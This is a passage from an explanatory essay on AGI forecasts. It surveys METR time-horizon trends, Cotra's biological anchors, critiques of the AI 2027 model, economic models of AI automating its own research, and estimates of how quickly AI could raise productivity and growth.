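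| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2046 |

The dates are 16 years apart because OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, relative to where they started. They became much better at finishing an afternoon's work some of the time, but hardly better at finishing 15 minutes' work nearly every time.

Neither date deserves much trust, because the trends cover only seven months and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to the agents. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

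Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's more detailed data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upwards for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. He puts Google's at nine minutes. Projections from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months, so Naam's case for a late date depends mainly on his finding that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly.

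Whether a 50% or an 80% success rate is the better guide depends on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer who can test a piece of code in a minute may use an agent that fails half the time, since she can discard the failures and try again. A hospital that has to review each of an agent's decisions as carefully as if it had made the decision itself saves little work. People who expect AGI soon tend to think about work that is easy to check, which is common in AI research. Doubters point out that most jobs include a lot of work that is hard to check.

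### Is more of the same enough?

Sceptics often say that current methods lack something AGI needs. If they are right, extrapolating METR's trend can't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows when someone will come up with the missing idea.

Learning on the job is the most common candidate for the ability that AI still lacks. METR compares AI to a new employee or freelance contractor who knows the trade but not the organisation. A good employee becomes more useful over months as she learns which clients are difficult and why an earlier project failed. Today's models mostly start each job without that experience. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an AI that writes excellent emails but can't follow up on a conversation with a colleague because it doesn't know what they discussed. People who predict early dates expect longer memories, better notes and access to company records to solve most of this.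 People who predict late dates think a model has to keep changing as it works, and that nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably. Tests made up of self-contained tasks can't settle this disagreement.

Marcus thinks that much of the recent improvement came from adding conventional software to language models, such as tools that run code and check the results, rather than from making the models larger. If so, METR's trend is poor evidence that scaling will be enough, though it is still evidence that AI systems are improving quickly. Which part of the system had improved would matter little to an employer. But the trend would depend on engineers continuing to find such additions, which is harder to project than computing power.

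Physical work may take longer to automate than either side's arguments about office work imply. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers play games at an expert level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. A task like loading a dishwasher can be hard to program even though almost everyone can do it. This matters more for forecasts of full automation than for forecasts of AGI, if AGI means the ability to do cognitive work.

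AI has weakened the sceptics' position by passing several of the tests they chose. In 2025 they often cited ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for people. GPT-4.5 scored less than 1% on the second version. When ARC Prize released a third version in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that version under ARC Prize's standard conditions. Anyone who had said that language models could never solve such puzzles was wrong. But ARC Prize had never claimed that success would amount to AGI, and a sceptic can reasonably reply that the puzzles tested only one of several missing abilities.

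Such a reply is more convincing if the sceptic says in advance what would change his mind. Marcus has suggested, as a test, that a model should be able to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Believers could likewise say how long AI would have to keep failing at open-ended research before they gave up on current methods.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI used biology to estimate the computation needed for training, because there was no good measure of AI's abilities. Her lowest estimate started from the human brain, for which her central figure was 10^15 operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that gives 10^24 operations for everything a person learns by adulthood. Her highest estimate started from the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^41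 operations.

Cotra put most of her weight, 65%, on estimates between these extremes, based on how much data neural networks need. These estimates depend heavily on how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback comes within seconds or minutes, training takes relatively little compute. Cotra considered three ranges, and each step up, from minutes to hours or days and then to months or years, multiplied the compute needed by about a thousand. She gave 5% to the lifetime estimate, 10% to the evolution estimate, 10% to one based on the size of the human genome, and 10% to the possibility that none of them was right.

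The date depends largely on how much computation training requires and how fast the usable supply grows. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached a limit, that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these trends multiply the usable supply by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by about eight years, and the difference between 10^24 and 10^41 moves it by more than 40. If the supply grew tenfold a year, the same differences would move the date by three years and 17 years.

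Forecasters can check the growth of computing power every year, but nobody can check the training requirement until someone builds transformative AI. The simplest version of the lifetime estimate has already failed, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly twenty times the computation it called for, and GPT-4 wasn't transformative. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that engineers needn't use computation the way brains or evolution did.

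### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project used METR's data, which didn't exist in 2020, to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" for *AI 2027*. It extrapolated time horizons and adjusted the result for AI's help with AI research. In many runs of its forecasting model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. His main target was that accelerating curve, for which he found little theoretical justification and no good fit to past data. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

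10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

This never exceeds 10d, however large n is. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months wherever it starts. If today's horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI would need ten more doublings, and it would take 33 months instead of 21 to reach tasks that take a person a working year. With a steady four-month doubling, it would take 68 months instead of 28. Assuming an accelerating curve therefore largely commits a forecaster to an early date, whatever AI can do now. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the group had shared publicly didn't match the curves in its model.

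Another critic ran the code and argued that two accelerating terms, the shrinking doubling time and the growing help from AI, determined the headline result. He also thought the group had counted the same evidence twice, since the recent speed-up in METR's data might already reflect AI's help.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, acknowledged and corrected errors in parts of the work but defended the approach. He thought the model should include both AI's help with research and the possibility that longer tasks become easier to master, because he saw the two as separate. In his view, every forecast of AGI relies on intuitive estimates, and publishing a rough model at least lets other people see them. He accepted that the model could have been more rigorous, but guessed that extra work would have led to similar conclusions about whether AGI by 2027 was plausible. He also denied that the model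 assumed an intelligence explosion, pointing out that superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2100 in more than a tenth of its runs.

A third critic thought the forecasts were too precise. He argued that a forecaster who can't say why she prefers 40 over 50 for some input should run the forecast with both numbers and publish the resulting range of medians. Lifland agreed that nobody could estimate the inputs precisely, but still thought it useful to publish a single distribution.

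The larger change came with the group's December 2025 model, which moved its dates later mainly by assuming that AI would help less with research early on. That weakened one of the two terms critics had identified. The group kept the other as an adjustable input, so users still have to decide whether each doubling will be easier than the last.

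## Could AI speed up its own development?

People who expect each doubling to be easier than the last usually argue that AI will take over the research that improves AI. Better systems would then help build even better ones, and progress could speed up even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. Progress could also slow, because research tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries.

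### An old argument and the dates that rest on it

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built one of the first formal models of this idea, based on the growth of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues discuss both in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), but reject Good's certainty. They point out that even if AI did all the research, progress could slow because ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

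Many people call the process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, distinguish the definitions in a note for METR (2026). Some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for improvement without human involvement, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. So a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true even if progress isn't accelerating.

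If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI could finish year-long tasks by 2028 without any acceleration. Forecasts of superintelligence by around 2028 require faster progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI research to be one of the exceptions, and thinks that AI that is good at it could make about six years' worth of progress, as much as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, in a single year.

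Forecasters use the same argument to answer sceptics who list abilities that AI lacks. Self-driving cars, for instance, took more than two decades to develop. AI Futures Project replies that AI needs so long because it learns inefficiently from data, and that this will improve like its other skills as AI contributes more to its own development. If AI speeds up its own development only a little, human researchers will have to develop the missing abilities at roughly their usual pace, and the very early dates will be much harder to defend.

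### When each doubling comes sooner

A simple model, adapted from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, shows what the argument requires. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, researchers have to double their effort each time A doubles just to keep A growing at the same rate. If β is 2, they have to quadruple it.

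Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient lets those chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to

A / A^β = A^(1 − β)

This rises with A only if β is less than 1. Economists often use the return to research, r = 1/β, which is the number of times A can double for each doubling of effort while keeping the same growth rate. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1.

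Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so the next three take 4.2 months, 3 months and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the next three take one year, two years and four years.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
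|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 23 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 44 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15½ years |

A return slightly above 1 produces an acceleration that people might hardly notice at first. A burst of progress is still possible if the return is below 1. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, every doubling would take a tenth of the time. Even with a return of 0.5, software would become 32 times as efficient in 19 months, although the next doubling alone would take another 19 months.

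In most industries, the return on research effort has been low. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips on schedule. Progress can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the fall in productivity. A company can copy an AI researcher as many times as its chips allow, while human researchers take decades to raise and train.

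### Experiments need chips too

AI researchers usually have to test an idea to find out whether it works. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

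How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers can sometimes reason that an idea will fail, or test it on a small model instead of a large one. To the extent that they can, labour and computing power are substitutes. If every idea needs its own large experiment, they are complements. A standard formula covers both possibilities:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

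L is research labour, whether human or AI, and E is computing power for experiments. A higher ρ means that one can replace the other more easily. Both L and E start at 1, and the table shows what happens if L grows a thousandfold while E stays the same.

| Relationship between labour and compute | ρ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 500-fold |
| Partial substitutes | Close to 0 | 32-fold |
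| Complements | −1 | Twofold |

In the last row, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort, so progress would eventually slow down. In the middle row, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so progress speeds up only if r is more than 2.

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to work out how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, call the findings inconclusive. It's also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they do, a fixed stock of chips would allow fewer useful experiments each year. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra computing power and comparing their results. That would be expensive,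 so the economists suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

New algorithms might also bring smaller gains than past ones did if companies stopped adding chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better algorithms had helped large training runs more than small ones. But companies were expanding their training runs when they developed those algorithms, so they had good reason to look for ones that worked well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms and found them.

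Companies could also escape the limit by buying more chips. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, adds this economic feedback to the technological kind. The two can together keep growth accelerating even when each would fade away on its own. But money takes longer to have an effect than software does, because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

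### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimated that doubling research inputs roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency (a return of about 1), because efficiency and the main inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. For progress to keep accelerating, a 4.5-point gain therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

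They then compared two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

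The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort should also grow by less than researchers' productivity, because research also depends heavily on computing power. For these reasons, the feedback is probably weaker than the figure of 9% a point suggests.

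The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from well under threefold to tenfold a year. Some cover only the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. Putting them into the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives very different results.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
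|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, a gain of 9% a point would be enough if research inputs grew only threefold, but they may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs grew as fast as efficiency, the return would be back at 1.

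An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last four would be 19% a point, enough to keep progress accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

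METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but this doesn't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself. A company can double its speed once by giving its staff a useful tool, then continue at the new speed. An intelligence explosion would require the speed to keep rising.

### More code without as much more progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude now writes most of the company's code, and that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase probably overstates how much faster AI was improving. Some of the extra code may be longer than it needs to be, or may serve experiments that nobody would have bothered with when writing code took more work.

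Writing code is also only one step in research. Someone has to choose a question, wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and check that the code does what it should. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.6

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it when Claude began producing more code and human review became the bottleneck.

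Anthropic's measure of how much research AI leads is more informative. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, the company reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic produced the figure itself and acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. If people would otherwise have done that 26%, and the rest went no faster than before, the work as a whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, if AI mostly led work that nobody would otherwise have done.

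By the same arithmetic, AI that did 90% of the work would allow at most a tenfold speed-up, and AI that did 99% would allow at most a hundredfold speed-up. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit more than automating all the earlier ones. This is why people who believe in an explosion care so much about full automation, and why the automated share could rise steadily for some time before progress sped up very much.

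OpenAI's figures need similar care. The September paper cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. But in October OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true if people often step in to correct the agents. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The researchers clearly find the agents useful, but the chart measures only spending, and an agent can spend a lot of money on an idea that fails.

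AI might also make quick progress on the easy problems and then get stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches, but this doesn't show that it can reach the high ones. Speeding up the training of a small language model was often hard for human researchers. METR estimates that each further 1% of speed took them about 16 hours of work, and The Decoder reports that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

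There is some evidence that AI is also getting better at choosing ideas. Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a good decision about the next step isn't the same as a good research programme, but judgement is one of the things sceptics expect AI to lack.

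### The warning of September 2026

The September paper has 22 authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions.

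Going from thousands to millions of researchers increases labour about a thousandfold. Depending on how easily labour can replace experiments, this could raise research effort 500-fold or merely double it, so the number of AI researchers alone isn't enough to conclude that an explosion would follow. The authors think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they also accept that these obstacles or a shortage of hardware could slow or prevent the process.

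They are more confident about automation itself. They think that within two years AI could do most complex research projects that now take months, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026). Clark had gone further in May, in *Automating AI Research* (2026), giving a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He called this a reluctant view and based it on public information. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Pachocki expected AI "research interns" by September 2026. OpenAI said that month that it had reached this goal, by its own measurements.

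Pachocki, Clark and several others signed the paper in a personal capacity, but much of its evidence comes from the companies they work for. This is a reason to want independent figures, though it's hard to see who else could have supplied the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could then check whether the feedback was getting close to the threshold.

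### AI that is good only at AI research

AI could also speed up its own progress in only a narrow range of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that most jobs require. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI could become superb at making training cheaper without learning to manage a construction site or judge a witness's credibility. Such a system might solve famous problems in mathematics while making slow progress in less well-defined work.

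Part of this dispute is about whether AI research is easy to check. Cindy Wu told Patel that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work, because AI systems learn to score well on a bad measure without getting better at what people care about. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that improvements in learning tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it works just as well for generating images.

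The history supports Patel on learning methods, but it doesn't show that every gain in efficiency will spread. A company can halve the cost of a calculation without making its model better at learning from experience. Some of those gains are also tightly limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed.

Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Patel thinks this progress doesn't depend on knowledge from people outside the field, because most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without being experts in anything else. That would make AI development easier to automate, but the comparison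 used public datasets and didn't cover the later training in which models learn particular kinds of work.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil assume

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind, differ mainly over how strong the feedback will be. On Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil described the scenario he doubts, a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data, and its AI uses them more and more efficiently. The feedback continues through many factors of ten before it fades, so perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

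If algorithms would otherwise triple in efficiency each year, ten years of progress would make them nearly 60,000 times as efficient, which is about 16 doublings. A return above 1 today wouldn't guarantee a gain that large, because the return would have to stay high while AI used up the easier improvements and experiments competed for the same chips. Someone can therefore accept that AI is speeding up research now and still doubt that the feedback will last long enough to produce superintelligence.

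Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that a company will fully automate AI research in 2027, but says it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a great deal after that. He expects this acceleration to remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, fairly quickly. He acknowledges some uncertainty about the acceleration, but much less than Erdil does.

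A forecast like theirs combines two judgements:

P(explosion) = P(full automation) × P(large acceleration, given full automation)

Suppose two people both give an 80% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2029, but one thinks a large acceleration would then be 65% likely and the other thinks 20%. Her overall chance of an explosion is 52% and his is 16%, which are close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's estimates, even though the two people agree about when AI will be able to do the research. Better coding agents would do little to settle their disagreement. They would learn much more from a company that had automated its research but could use only the chips it already owned.

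## If such systems are built, how quickly would the economy change?

If a company built AGI tomorrow, hospitals, courts and factories would at first work as they did before. Economists disagree widely about what would happen next. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, estimated that year that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In some growth models, output rises by 30% in a single year. These results differ partly because Acemoglu was estimating the effects of tools like those of 2024, while the models assume AI that can replace people in every job. The harder question is how fast an economy would move from the first kind of AI to the second.

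### Four steps, each with its own speed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on the steps between a discovery and its effects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes four:

- invention, such as a new way of training AI models;
- innovation, when companies turn inventions into products;
- adoption, when people and firms start using the products;
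- reorganisation, when firms change their procedures, and societies their laws and habits, to suit the technology.

Jotwell uses lawyers as an example. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. Most law firms then have to start using the tool, and they may have to change how they train junior lawyers and charge clients before they gain much from it.

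Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, a legal tool based on it takes two years to build and test, half of all law firms have bought the tool after another eight years, and those firms need five more years to reorganise. The whole process takes 15½ years, and it would still take more than 15 if the model were developed in six weeks.

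Electrification followed this pattern. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* explains that inventors developed electric motors in the late 1800s, but that motors didn't transform factories until about fifty years later. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a central shaft, and every machine had to stand along the shaft. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of materials. (The two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues give for the same delay start from first adoption.)

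The early steps also depend on lessons from the later ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero took three hours to become better at chess than any person, because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Second Thoughts repeats the essay's example of a program that Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Much of what an AI would need to know to do a job well is also not written down, and only employees know it.

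### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses Hulten's theorem to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to the theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, productivity rises by roughly the task's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage by which its cost falls. If bookkeeping made up 2% of the economy and became 10% cheaper, productivity would rise by about 0.2%.

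For AI, the calculation needs four numbers:

- 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help a good deal;
- 23% of those are worth automating within ten years;
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each such task;
- labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

Acemoglu's abstract puts the gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years, slightly less than these inputs give. He thought even this might be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on cost savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that Acemoglu expected smaller savings on complex work that depends on context.

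The 23% figure has the weakest basis because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system. A firm can rent a language model for a few dollars, so the share of language tasks worth automating could be much higher.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put newer evidence into the same framework. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some had no AI, and the others had one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute for work of acceptable quality. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by another 8%. Merali extended that trend by five years, to the middle of the coming decade, and got workers who were 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a gain of 175%. He then calculated

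0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

That is almost 30 times Acemoglu's result, but the two calculations don't measure the same thing. Merali left out the 23%, arguing that running AI costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. He also used a 175% productivity gain where the method requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost. The table corrects this error and changes the other inputs.

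| Inputs changed | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| AI saves 64% of labour cost | 1.7% | 0.16% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Both of these | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Both, and half of all tasks are exposed | 18% | 1.7% |
| AI does all work for nothing | 57% | 4.6% |

A gain of 0.7% a year would be large, since total factor productivity in rich countries has generally grown by about 1% a year or less in recent decades. So someone can accept Acemoglu's method and still expect AI to have ten times the effect he estimated.

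The last row is absurd, because an economy with free labour could grow by far more than 57%. Acemoglu's formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. The formula therefore can't produce explosive growth whatever numbers go into it, so it can't test whether AGI would transform the economy.

The method also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, and it leaves out new tasks, new products and faster scientific progress. Acemoglu acknowledged that AI might change science but didn't expect large effects within ten years. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that he claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but left out the most important parts of it. It argues that productivity growth could double, from 1% a year to 2%, if AI made research rely more on computing power and less on people. That would add about 10% to output over ten years, roughly 15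 times Acemoglu's figure. This is only a possibility, but Acemoglu's estimate gives no reason to reject it.

### The case for explosive growth

Investment in machines alone runs into diminishing returns because firms can't build more workers to use them. Once every worker has a good computer, for example, a second one adds little. AI that could replace people in every job would remove this limit. An economy could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, use the extra output to buy more of them, and so on.

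In 2021, Tom Davidson examined for Open Philanthropy whether advanced AI could cause explosive growth, which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at its usual 3%. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

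Erdil and Besiroglu present two main versions of the argument. In the first, the economy uses its extra output to pay for research as well as for machines. Growth then accelerates if

r + b > 1

Here r is the return to research, and b measures how much output rises with the number of machines and AI workers. If doubling them doubles output, b is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so growth accelerates if b is above 0.68. An economy that can keep building more chips can accelerate with a much lower return to research than a company with a fixed stock of chips, which needs a return above 1 for its progress to keep speeding up.

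Their second version assumes no new technology at all. Output grows by more than 30% a year if the cost of equipping one AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that people save and invest. At a saving rate of 20%, typical of Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about that much in 2023, but some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher. A cost of $150,000 would mean that people had to invest their whole income. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, so even that cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years.

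The estimate leaves out robots. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, and even a country that saved 40% of its income would need AI workers to cost less than about $40,000. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for building, nursing or farming, unless mass production makes robots a lot cheaper.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulated an economy in which machines learn to do ever more complex tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, as it has in rich countries for a century. If they can do everything after 20 years, or after five, growth eventually settles at 18% a year, and output doubles about every four years. The 18% follows from a short formula:

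(0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.18

The 0.50 means that $100 of machines produce $50 of output a year. The 0.04 measures how impatient people are to consume, 0.10 is the rate at which machines wear out, and 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to saving now and consuming more later. If $100 of machines produced only $30 a year, growth would be 8%. Either growth rate would transform society, but the exact rate depends on an assumption about machines that don't exist yet.

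Rapid growth wouldn't necessarily benefit workers in these simulations. Wages collapse before machines can do every task, because people compete with machines that firms can build in any number. In the fastest scenario, this takes about three years. In another scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to rise around the ninth year, when there are so many machines that workers are scarce again. That scenario resembles one in which AI can do most office work but struggles with physical work.

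### What the remaining tasks hold back

Many economists reply that output depends on the tasks that AI can't do. An airline with free software still needs planes, pilots and runways. As automated work gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on everything else, so further improvements in automation matter less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth stays slow because tasks are poor substitutes for one another and human work improves only slowly.

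Suppose half of the economy's tasks are automated and half are not, and that the two halves are complements, with ρ = −1 in the formula for research labour and computing power. If AI makes the automated half x times as productive, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (½ / x + ½)

| Productivity of the automated half | Total output |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times |
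| 1,000 times | 1.998 times |

The step from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 1%, because output, like research effort in the same formula, can at most double.

That example keeps every worker in the same job. If the people whose work AI had taken over moved to the remaining half of the tasks, those tasks would have twice as many workers, and output could rise fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move in this way and get much larger numbers. If f is the share of tasks that still need people, and AI does the rest at practically no cost, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/f if workers stay put and 1/f² if they move.

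| Tasks that still need people | Limit if workers stay | Limit if workers move | Growth per year if output reaches the second limit in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5% |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 10% |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 17% |

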